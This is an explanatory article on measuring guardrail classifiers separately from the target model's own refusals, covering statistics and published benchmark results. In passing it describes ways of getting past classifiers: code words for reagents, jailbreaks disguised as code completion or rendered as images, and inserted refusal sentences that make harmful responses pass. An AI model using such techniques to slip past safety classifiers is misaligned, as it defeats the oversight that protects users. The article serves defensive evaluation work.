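# Measuring a guardrail classifier separately from the model it protects

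## The two places where a harmful request can be refused

A guardrail classifier is separate from the language model it protects, which is called the target model. It reads the prompts sent to the target model, the model's responses, or both, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Companies that offer language models use these classifiers to stop requests for help with weapons, malware, self-harm and similar subjects. The target model's developer has normally also trained it to decline harmful requests, so either the classifier can block a harmful request or the target model can refuse it.

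The target model and its classifiers form a pipeline, and safety tests usually give one figure for the whole of it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that this figure is a sum over both components, but the people who publish and read it attribute it to the classifier. This mistake is an attribution confound, because part of the figure comes from the target model's refusals.

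### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chat service how to make a nerve agent. The prompt goes first to an input classifier, which returns either a verdict (safe or unsafe) or a score that the operator compares with a threshold. If the classifier flags the prompt, the request ends there. According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, then discards whatever the model was computing and sends the user a message that the AWS customer wrote in advance. In Azure OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the call instead fails with an HTTP 400 error, and the application's developer decides what to show the user.

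If the input classifier passes the prompt, the target model receives it. The model may answer or write a refusal in its own words, perhaps with a reason or a suggestion of where to find help. The output classifier then receives the refusal just as it would an answer.

The output classifier reads the response, either alone or together with the prompt. AWS replaces a flagged response with a second prepared message or masks the sensitive parts, and passes an unflagged one to the application unchanged. Many services, however, stream a response to the user while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier built at Anthropic for streamed responses. It produces a new score at every token (a word or fragment of a word) and stops the stream once the score passes a threshold, so the user may already have the beginning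 of an answer. During testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the content, and one report looked like a complete break of the system until the researchers found the error.

A blocked request doesn't always end in a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, which answers instead. A classifier can also fail to run. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, with an error notice in the response's metadata. A tester who overlooks that notice is measuring the target model alone.

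### Refusal training and added classifiers

In refusal training, the developer adjusts the target model's parameters until the model tends to decline harmful requests. This tendency is part of the model, so it can't be separated and installed elsewhere, and further training may strengthen or weaken it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a system's safeguards, can also overcome it. Microsoft's definition of a user prompt attack includes provoking a model into behaviour "it was trained to avoid". Under that definition, the attack targets the model's training, and the classifier is a second barrier.

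A classifier has its own parameters, training data and threshold, and the operator can usually change all of these without changing the target model. AWS says its guardrails work with any text or image model on its platform. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, so responding to a new threat means writing new rules and retraining the classifier. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a revision of this sort to Fable 5's biology classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, the revision cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

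Classifiers differ in what they read. Many are language models that read text and can check either the prompts sent to the target model or the responses it produces. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 classifiers that anyone can download, including Alibaba's Qwen Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety, IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard. The comparison also includes WildGuard, which classifies both prompts and responses.

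Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another that judged responses without seeing the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could defeat the response classifier by instructing the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Their exchange classifier addresses this by judging the response in the context of the prompt that produced it.

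The same work adds a linear probe, a classifier that doesn't read text but computes a weighted sum of the target model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that reads the text, and the final score combines the two. A probe needs almost no extra compute because the target model has already computed the activations. It is less separate from the target model than the other designs are, because its weights fit one particular model.

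### The basic measures

A classifier's detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items shown to it that it blocks. Harsh and colleagues tested their 14 classifiers on labelled prompts without a target model and found detection rates from 15.79% to 83.97%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier blocks. It can be measured with XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts containing alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.00% on XSTest for its own classifier, LR-Guard.

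A classifier's detection rate and false positive rate should be read together. A classifier that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate, and lowering the threshold for blocking generally stops more harmful items and more harmless ones. Anthropic states that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign uses as a safety margin. Developers often also report the share of live traffic that a classifier flags, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.05% for their latest system. This flag rate includes correct blocks, but because nearly all live traffic is harmless, it is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate.

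The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that end in a response judged harmful. It measures the classifier and target model together, so it needs to be reported with the undefended baseline, which is the attack success rate of the same model on the same prompts without the classifier. Some researchers report refusal rates instead. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, and the system without classifiers refused 14%. A reader who saw only the first number would credit the classifiers with refusals that the target model makes on its own.

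When there are thousands of responses, an automated judge, itself a language model, normally decides which ones count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues use one judge for harm and another for refusals, and count an empty response as a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues have a model list the details that a harmful answer would contain, and count a response as harmful if it contains at least half as many of them as an unguarded model's answer does. Absolute rates therefore depend on the judge as well as the system. Such a judge also works from the final text, so it can label a response a refusal without identifying which component wrote it.

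### Why the user cannot tell a block from a refusal

An example pipeline has an input classifier and a target model, and it returns a short apology whenever it blocks a prompt. Four harmful prompts cover the possible outcomes.

| Prompt | Classifier | Target model | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blocks | Would have answered | A refusal |
| B | Passes | Refuses | A refusal |
| C | Blocks | Would have refused anyway | A refusal |
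| D | Passes | Answers | A harmful answer |

The pipeline stops three of the four prompts, A, B and C, and all three look the same to the user. The classifier stops two of them, but it prevents a harmful answer only on prompt A.

The wording of the message is little help in telling whether the guardrail or the model refused, because the operator chooses it. AWS's *UpdateGuardrail* requires the customer to supply one message for blocked prompts and another for blocked responses. A sample message in Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings > Blocked Input Messaging*, a settings page from a vendor of cloud-management software, is "Sorry, the model cannot answer this question," even though the guardrail blocked the prompt.

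A developer who has the full technical response can often tell whether the classifier or the model refused the request. Microsoft's error codes show when a prompt or completion was filtered. On Claude Fable 5, a classifier block and a model refusal both return the stop reason "refusal", but *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) directs developers to an additional field that names the category of classifier responsible. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists an empty category as a normal value for this field when a refusal matches no named policy area.

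These records distinguish B from A and C, but they can't distinguish A from C because the block came before the target model's response could appear. Finding out what the model would have done requires running the prompt without the block. One way is to use detect mode, described in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, in which the guardrail reports its finding but takes no action.

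Prompts like C are common enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues disguised 100 harmful requests as code-completion tasks and sent them to Pixtral-12B, an openly available model that accepts text and images. WildGuard blocked 28 of them, but the attack success rate fell by only 16 percentage points, from 60% to 44%. Allowing for some randomness in the model's answers, about 12 of the blocked requests would have produced nothing harmful anyway.

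A classifier that does nothing can go unnoticed on prompts like B. In another test, the same researchers rendered harmful requests as images of text and sent them to the model InternVL3-8B. With an image-reading classifier in front of the model, the judge counted 100 refusals in 100 responses, 99 of them produced by the classifier. With a text-only classifier, the judge still counted 91 refusals, though the classifier had produced none of them.

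### Who needs the classifier's own figure

The classifier's own performance matters to anyone who has to treat it as a separate component. It may not matter to a person who uses one fixed chat service, because a refusal protects equally well whichever component wrote it.

When a buyer compares guardrail products, a vendor's test figure may include refusals by the model used in the test, but the buyer will install the product in front of a different model. Harsh and colleagues found large differences in detection rates, so a test model that refuses many harmful requests could make a poor guardrail look like a good one.

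A developer about to change the target model also needs to know how much of the protection comes from the classifier, since the old model's refusals will be lost. In the image tests, two text-only classifiers blocked no images, yet the attack success rate was only 4% with either one in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, because that model refuses most of the requests by itself. With the same classifiers in front of Pixtral-12B, which readily answers such requests, the rates were 59% and 61%. A developer who credited the classifiers with the 4% rate would have wrongly expected a similar rate after switching to Pixtral-12B.

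Anyone assessing a safety claim must also know which component the claim rests on. Cunningham and colleagues report that their exchange classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the older design, but the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4 and the older one guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. They disclose this difference and argue that it matters little because earlier work found that the system's robustness depended mainly on the classifier. They may well be right about their system, but the two figures measure whole pipelines, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the classifier.

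A developer can remove the target model's refusals from the measurement by putting the classifier in front of a compliant model, which answers harmful requests. Training a model for helpfulness but not for harmlessness produces a compliant model, known as a helpful-only model. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to measure its ability to run influence campaigns, a task that the fully trained model refused.

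## How the combined figure hides the classifier's detection rate

An attack on a pipeline with an input classifier succeeds only if the classifier lets the prompt through and the target model then answers it harmfully. The attack success rate is therefore one number that depends on two unknowns.

Let d be the classifier's detection rate on a set of attack prompts, and let m be the share of the same prompts that the target model refuses when it has no classifier in front of it. The classifier then misses a share 1 − d, and the model answers a share 1 − m. If the model is just as likely to answer the prompts that the classifier misses as the ones it catches, the two components fail independently and the shares multiply:

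attack success rate = (1 − d)(1 − m)

In practice, m includes more than refusals. An attack also fails when the model's answer is too vague or garbled for the judge to count as harmful, so m equals one minus the undefended baseline.

### Two classifiers behind a model that refuses

Suppose the target model refuses 90% of attacks by itself. Classifier A detects 90% of attacks and classifier B detects 40%. The formula gives these attack success rates:

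| Target model | With classifier A | With classifier B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 90% of attacks | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
| Complies with every attack | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

B misses six times as many attacks as A in both rows. But the model that refuses would stop 90% of attacks without a classifier, so a vendor could truthfully say that B's pipeline with that model stops 94%, which sounds close to A's 99%.

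Published results closely match this example. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey with its own benchmark ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge), reports both the attack success rate and the share of attack prompts that each guardrail lets through. In one test of 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had written and circulated, WildGuard detected 96.7% and Meta's Llama Guard detected 43.7%. When the guardrails were placed in front of the openly available model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 0.4% with WildGuard and 6.2% with Llama Guard. The guardrails differed by 53 points in detection but only about 6 points in attack success, because the model alone gave a harmful answer to only 7.8% of the prompts.

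### The floor effect

A small gap also takes more prompts to detect. For a test with an 80% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the usual normal approximation gives the number of prompts needed for each pipeline:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two attack success rates. The formula gives about 200 prompts per pipeline to tell 1% from 6%, and about 10 to tell 10% from 60%. The approximation is crude for a sample as small as 10. Even if the pipelines produce exactly the expected results, one success against six, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With a continuity correction, the two requirements become roughly 250 and 17, so the test still needs about fifteen times as many prompts with the model that refuses.

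This is a floor effect. As the scores approach zero, the lowest possible value, the differences between classifiers shrink too. The problem grows as models get better at refusing. If the target model refused 99% of attacks, A and B would score 0.1% and 0.6%, and a tester would need about 2,200 prompts for each to tell them apart.

Telling two good classifiers apart is harder still. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a two-sided comparison of a 1% harm rate with a 0.5% rate takes about 4,670 prompts per arm. Behind a model that refuses 90% of attacks, those rates correspond to classifiers that detect 90% and 95%. With a compliant model, comparing the same two classifiers would take about 430 prompts per arm. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, have 520 and 400 prompts. Kaur puts the chance of detecting the difference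 between 1% and 0.5% at 22.6% with AdvBench and 18.7% with HarmBench, even using a more lenient one-sided test.

Real prompt sets also provide less information than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on the same template. In one of Kaur's examples, a correlation of only 0.1 within families of ten prompts nearly halves the effective sample size, so A and B would need almost 400 prompts instead of 200.

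A perfect score is just as hard to interpret. Kaur notes that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts puts the true rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If the target model refuses 90% of attacks, and the model and classifier fail independently, the classifier must detect at least 94% of attacks. If the model refuses 99.5%, the rate is already below 0.57% without the classifier, so the perfect score is no evidence that the classifier detects anything.

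The *SoK* benchmark includes a case where the model resisted almost every attack on its own, so the attack success rate hardly distinguished between very different guardrails. The case used 100 attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, generated with AutoDAN, a method that evolves readable jailbreak prompts by repeated mutation and selection. Only 2% succeeded without a guardrail. A filter that looks for improbable text blocked none of the attacks, Llama Guard blocked 52 and Meta's smaller Prompt Guard blocked 58, yet the attack success rate was 2% with each of them. WildGuard blocked 98 and brought the rate to zero. Judged by attack success rate alone, WildGuard and the filter that blocked nothing differ by only two prompts.

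Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found the same pattern with linear probes on the model Vicuna-7B. On plainly worded harmful requests, a probe at a middle layer blocked 89% and one at an early layer blocked 21%. The attack success rate was 3% with either probe and 7% without a probe. They chose Vicuna as their main target because its refusal training is weak, and they could not study how safeguards fail together if the safeguards rarely failed.

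Errors by the automated judge also matter more when attack success rates are close to zero. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their judge the same text twice, its two verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed for 4.7% of pairs. That hardly matters when comparing success rates of 10% and 60%, but it is about as large as the difference between 1% and 6%.

### When the classifier and the model miss the same attacks

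More prompts would overcome the floor effect, but they would not recover d if the two components don't fail independently. Suppose a classifier detects 50% of attacks and the model refuses 90%. Out of 100 attacks, the classifier blocks 50 and the model would answer 10. The attack success rate is 0% if the classifier blocks all 10 of those, and 10%, the same as without the classifier, if it misses them all. If the two failed independently, the rate would be 5%, but d and m alone allow anything from 0% to 10%.

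The worst case can arise under ordinary conditions. A classifier may catch bluntly worded requests and miss disguised ones. If the model refuses every blunt request, the classifier's 50 blocks prevent no harm, because the model would have refused those requests anyway.

For any d and m, the attack success rate lies between these limits:

- Lowest: 1 − d − m, or zero if that is negative
- Highest: the smaller of 1 − d and 1 − m

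Where it falls between them depends on the correlation ρ between the two components' failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation for two safeguards that receive the same input. With the target model as the second safeguard, it becomes:

attack success rate = (1 − d)(1 − m) + ρ√[d(1 − d)m(1 − m)]

When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the simple product. In the example, the square root is 0.15, so a correlation of 0.2 would raise the attack success rate from 5% to 8%. The correlation here must be between minus one third and one third, because those values produce the limits of 0% and 10%. Researchers using the formula have to measure ρ, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did for pairs of safeguards, because it can't be calculated from the combined figure alone.

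A buyer usually knows the pipeline's attack success rate s, and perhaps m, and wants to find d. Rearranging the limits shows that d lies between 1 − m − s and 1 − s. The pipeline with classifier A had an attack success rate of 1% behind a model that refuses 90% of attacks, so A could detect from 9% to 99% of attacks. The pipeline with classifier B had a 6% success rate behind the same model, so B could detect from 4% to 94%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so a buyer couldn't conclude that A detects more attacks than B without assuming independence.

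The ranges are this wide because the model refuses 90 of every 100 attacks whatever the classifier does. Whether the classifier blocks all 90 of those or none, the attack success rate is the same, but the detection rate differs by 90 percentage points. If the model complies with every attack, m is zero, so both ends of the range equal 1 − s and d can be calculated exactly from the attack success rate.

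### What a before-and-after comparison identifies

A tester who runs the same model on the same prompts with and without the classifier can still learn something exact. The undefended attack success rate is the share of attacks that the model answers. The defended rate is the share that the model answers and the classifier also misses. Dividing the second by the first gives the classifier's miss rate on the attacks that the model would have answered:

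miss rate on answered attacks = defended attack success rate ÷ undefended attack success rate

The incremental detection rate is one minus this ratio. It is 90% for classifier A, where the figure falls from 10% to 1%, and 40% for classifier B, where it falls from 10% to 6%. These rates equal the detection rates because the example assumed independence, but the calculation doesn't require that assumption. In the example with 50% detection, the incremental rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the before-and-after comparison would measure it.

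The two rates are sometimes close. In the code-completion test by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, WildGuard blocked 28% of all attacks and, by this calculation, about 27% of those that Pixtral-12B would have answered.

The division works only if the classifier is the only thing that changes between the two runs. Many attack methods break this condition because they rewrite their prompts in response to the system they are attacking. In the *SoK* benchmark, X-Teaming, an automated attacker that works over several turns of conversation, succeeded in 91% of its attempts on the unguarded Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It succeeded in 96% behind the filter for improbable text, so the division would give that filter a miss rate of 105%. The filter blocked nothing, so the extra five percentage points must come from variation in the attacks, the model's answers or the judging.

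Attack effort can also differ between the defended and undefended systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each search against a safeguard from the prompts their earlier search had found against the bare model. This is realistic, but it means the defended system faces more search than the undefended one, so the ratio can make a safeguard look worse than it would on a fixed set of prompts.

The floor effect also applies to the ratio. If the model answers 10 of 100 prompts, the incremental detection rate is calculated from only those 10. The other 90 don't affect it, however many of them the classifier blocks.

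### Anthropic's result from early 2025

Anthropic tested its first constitutional classifiers in a large before-and-after comparison on one model. Anthropic has since replaced that system, but the figures are still a good example of how much such a comparison can show.

Sharma and colleagues generated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons by combining known jailbreak methods, tricks from internal testing, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. They discarded any prompt that did not get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They also separated out 5,681 attacks whose techniques did not appear in the classifiers' augmented training data. The target model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

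In its announcement, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Dividing 4.4 by 86 gives a miss rate of about 5%, so the classifiers blocked about 95% of the attacks that Claude would have answered. Anthropic's summary that the guarded system refused over 95% of attempts (100% minus 4.4%) also counts attacks that Claude would have stopped unaided. The two figures are nearly equal only because Claude alone stopped just 14% of attacks. If Claude had stopped 90% and the classifiers had blocked the same share of the rest, the guarded system would have stopped 99.5%.

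The result is a sound estimate of what the classifiers added to this model. The model and the grading were the same in both conditions, and the gap of more than 80 points is far too large to come from chance or a few errors by the judge. But the gap isn't the classifiers' detection rate on all the attacks, because the two figures don't show how many of the 14% that Claude stopped would also have been caught by the classifiers. The limits from the previous section put the detection rate between about 82% and 96%. That range is narrow compared with classifier A's because the model refused so few of the attacks.

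The range is wider in another test from the same work. Sharma and colleagues sampled prompts from people who had spent weeks trying to break an earlier version of the system. The attack success rate on these prompts was about 14% for the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input classifier, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The incremental detection rate for the two classifiers together is again about 96%. But their detection rate on the whole sample could be anywhere from about 14% to 99.5%, because 86% of the prompts produced no harmful answer even without classifiers.

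Refusal training explains little of that 86%. The same prompts succeeded only about 16% of the time against the helpful-only model, which had no such training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the safeguards, so even a full answer often contained nothing harmful. When few attacks would succeed without the classifier, the combined figure can therefore hide the classifier's detection rate, even if the model refuses almost nothing.

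The 95% was also measured on a particular set of machine-generated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 339 people took part. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a single jailbreak that worked on every question. People who adapt to a classifier can find the attacks it misses, and a rate measured on fixed prompts doesn't show how long that will take.

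### The same classifier in front of two models

Target models differ in which attacks they answer, so the incremental detection rate can change with the target model even when the classifier and the prompts stay the same. The detection rate of a classifier that reads only prompts doesn't depend on the target model. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an eight-billion-parameter guardrail classifier in front of Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more. The classifier blocked 96% to 98% of prompts, depending on the type of attack, and the rates were identical for the two models.

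The *SoK* benchmark allows a comparison of both rates. It sent the 1,000 circulated jailbreak prompts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to Vicuna-13B, with Llama Guard checking the prompts for each model. The prompts were fixed, so Llama Guard received the same text both times. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that Llama Guard blocked | 43.7% | 43.7% |
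| Attack success without a guardrail | 7.8% | 47.4% |
| Attack success with Llama Guard | 6.2% | 19.4% |
| Incremental detection rate | 21% | 59% |

Llama Guard made the same 437 blocks in both tests. They prevented about 16 harmful answers when it was placed in front of Llama-3 and about 280 when it was placed in front of Vicuna. The Llama-3 figure is uncertain because it is based on only 78 answered attacks, but chance in a sample of that size doesn't explain a gap between 21% and 59%.

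Independence fails in both tests, in opposite directions. With a detection rate of 43.7%, the simple product predicts an attack success rate of 4.4% for Llama-3 and 26.7% for Vicuna. The real rate for Llama-3 was higher than predicted, so Llama Guard missed a disproportionate share of the few attacks that Llama-3 answered. The real rate for Vicuna was lower. One plausible explanation is that some of the 1,000 prompts ask for little that a judge would score as harmful. Such prompts fail against any model and give the classifier little to flag.

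Suppose a developer had used the 21% incremental rate measured on Llama-3 to predict the attack success rate on Vicuna. They would have predicted about 38%, nearly twice the true 19.4%. Using Vicuna's incremental rate to predict the result for Llama-3, they would have predicted about 3%, half the true rate. The detection rate gives better predictions in both directions, though not accurate ones.

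The choice of threshold also depends on the target model. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out to design a classifier that minimises the sum of the pipeline's attack success rate and the classifier's false positive rate. Catching an attack that the model would have refused doesn't lower the attack success rate, but every harmless prompt wrongly blocked raises the false positive rate. An operator who uses this sum to tune a classifier for a model that refuses nearly every attack will tend to choose a lenient threshold, and should retune the classifier before using it with a model that answers more of them.

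## Why output classifiers look idle or accurate behind a model that refuses

An input classifier receives the same attack prompts whichever target model it protects, but an output classifier receives only what the target model writes. When the model refuses an attack, its response contains nothing harmful, so a good output classifier and a useless one will both let it through.

If the model alone stops a share m of N attacks, it produces N(1 − m) harmful responses. An output classifier with detection rate d then makes this number of correct blocks:

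output blocks = d × (1 − m) × N

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks to a model that stops 90% of them. The output classifier then receives 100 harmful responses and blocks 80. Its detection rate is 80%, but dividing its blocks by the number of prompts gives 8%, which makes it look idle. If the model stopped 99% of attacks, that figure would fall to 0.8% with the same classifier. A log of blocks doesn't show how many harmful responses the classifier missed. To calculate the detection rate, someone has to read the responses it passed and count the harmful ones.

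*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests one output classifier behind two versions of the Tulu-2 model. The classifier, MD-Judge, is openly available and judges a response together with its prompt. On 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, MD-Judge cut the attack success rate of the ordinary version from 79.8% to 25.7%, preventing about 1,080 successful attacks. The other version had extra safety training, and MD-Judge cut its rate only from 2.3% to 1.9%, preventing about 8.

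Most of that difference arises because the safety-trained model left only about 46 successful attacks for MD-Judge to find. But MD-Judge also stopped a smaller share of them, about 17% compared with 68%. The few answers that safety training fails to prevent may be harder to recognise as harmful. Or some may not have been harmful at all, because the automated judge in this test labelled responses as compliance or refusal.

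Adding MD-Judge to the safety-trained model raised the refusal rate from 1.2% to 10.1% on 250 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, or about 22 extra refusals.

### Unit 42's comparison of three cloud platforms

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* The group finished the tests before 10 March 2025, so the results may not describe the platforms' current filters.

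The researchers took 123 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreaks, using only those that human evaluators had already judged successful. They used the same underlying model on every platform and turned on all the safety filters at their strictest settings.

The three platforms' input filters blocked 65, 112 and 114 of the 123 prompts (53%, 91% and 93%). These are true detection rates because the model's refusals don't affect them. The third platform's filter had the highest rate, but it also blocked 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions, while the other two blocked one and six.

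Unit 42's main results table lists only 2, 1 and 0 blocks for the output filters, or 1.6%, 0.8% and zero. Unit 42 notes that the model often refused, leaving the output filters nothing to block, but it still calculates the percentages from all 123 prompts.

Suppose only 13 of the 123 responses were harmful. Two blocks would then mean a detection rate of 15%, not 1.6%. If none were harmful, zero blocks would be the correct result but would not show whether the filter can detect harm.

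Unit 42's experiments separated the output filters from the input filters, but not from the model. Unit 42 describes one experiment with only the input filters on and another with only the output filters on, and says this approach measured each layer "without interference". Turning off the input filters stopped them from blocking prompts before they reached the model, but the model itself still refused.

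Later in the same report, Unit 42 says that with input filtering off, the model refused 109 of the 123 prompts on each platform, even though every prompt had worked as a jailbreak before. Each output filter therefore had only 14 harmful responses to find. The filters blocked 9, 13 and 8 of them.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output blocks in the main table, as a share of 123 prompts | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
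| Output blocks with input filtering off, as a share of 123 prompts | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| The same blocks, as a share of 14 harmful responses | 64% | 93% | 57% |
| Model refusals plus output blocks, as a share of 123 prompts | 96% | 99% | 95% |

Only the third row gives detection rates. In the last row, Unit 42 adds the model's refusals to each filter's blocks, for totals of 118, 122 and 117 prompts. By that measure, the filter that missed 6 of 14 harmful responses looks almost as good as the one that missed one.

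The first two rows should agree if both came from tests with input filtering off. Unit 42 describes the 2, 1 and 0 blocks first as results with input filtering off and then as blocks on prompts that had passed the input filter. The second description fits the other numbers better. Among prompts that passed the input filters, the report counts five harmful answers on Platform 1 and none on the other two. Adding the blocked responses means the output filters received 7, 1 and 0 harmful responses on Platforms 1, 2 and 3. On this reading, Platform 3's output filter blocked nothing because it received no harmful responses, so its score of zero, the lowest of the three, was not a failure.

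Even the detection rates in the third row are too uncertain to rank the platforms, because Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between 13 and 8 blocks out of 14. Unit 42 also has a commercial interest in the result, since its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that protect AI systems and the report advertises them. The platforms are anonymous, so others can't easily check the findings. The report does include the counts needed to correct its main table.

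### How refusals raise the accuracy score

A tester may instead score an output classifier on all responses, counting how often it correctly labels them harmful or harmless. A large number of refusals then makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, because refusals count as harmless and are among the easiest harmless responses to recognise.

A hypothetical classifier detects half of harmful responses. It wrongly blocks 20% of harmless answers on sensitive subjects, such as medical advice about overdoses, but only 1% of refusals. The table shows its results on 100 harmful responses and 100 of those harmless answers, first without refusals and then with 800 refusals added.

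| | Without refusals | With 800 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 3% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% |

The classifier is equally good in both tests, but a buyer who saw only accuracy and false positives would think it did much better in the second. Even a classifier that never blocks anything would score 89% accuracy on the 123 responses in the Unit 42 test, with no false positives, because 109 of those responses were refusals.

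Unit 42 found almost no false positives from the output filters on its 1,000 harmless prompts, and attributes this to the model rarely writing anything harmful in reply to a harmless request. But the filters could have wrongly flagged any of those harmless answers, so the low rate does reflect their accuracy. The rate may not hold for text that is harder to classify, since most of the prompts were general questions, mathematics, photography descriptions and Python code.

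A classifier can also be good at recognising refusals but not harm. Rao and colleagues tested classifiers on both tasks using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the detection rate with the share of positive verdicts that are correct. For classifiers without a refusal label, they counted a "safe" verdict as a refusal and a "harmful" verdict as compliance. A classifier from the HarmBench project scored 89.8 at separating refusals from compliance on harmful prompts, but 45.7 at separating harmful responses from harmless ones across both harmful and harmless prompts.

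Some of that gap comes from the mix of responses, because F1 tends to be lower when positive cases are rare. But the best classifiers scored about 77 on the same harm test, so the mix can't explain all of it. If a target model only ever refused harmful prompts or answered them harmfully, the HarmBench classifier would look much better than it is.

### The refusal-cue shortcut

A classifier may learn to treat refusal wording as evidence that a response is safe. It could then pass a harmful response because it also contains a sentence of refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues called this the refusal-cue shortcut in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026) and looked for its origin in two training datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. WildGuardMix is used to train the WildGuard classifier, and GR-Train is used to train GuardReasoner, a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

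Among WildGuardMix's 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, all 10,651 refusals were labeled harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful. A classifier could do well on this data by detecting refusals instead of harm. By the audit's counts, labeling every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would match 89% of the WildGuardMix labels and 93% of the GR-Train labels.

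How developers build such data encourages this pattern. For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to a group of models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply, producing matched pairs of responses. Their labelling rules also count a response that refuses and then complies as compliance. This rule partly explains why the data contain no harmful refusals, and it means that some of the harmful training responses may still contain refusal wording.

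Feng and colleagues then tested whether classifiers had learned the shortcut. They took responses labeled harmful by humans or automatically, inserted a short refusal sentence into each and left the rest unchanged. Their detection failure rate is the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of three refusal sentences changed the classifier's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that weren't refusals.

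The results below are for 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix, with the extra sentence at the beginning.

| Classifier | Training data | Detection rate on original responses | Failure rate, refusal sentences | Failure rate, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
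| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

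WildGuard detected 67% of the original harmful responses, but only about 30% after the researchers added any one of three refusal sentences. Control sentences had almost no effect, so the refusal rather than the extra text caused the drop. Complete refusals had a stronger effect than fragments of the same sentences. On a second test set of 394 harmful responses, WildGuard's failure rate was between 55% and 59% whether the refusal came at the beginning, middle or end.

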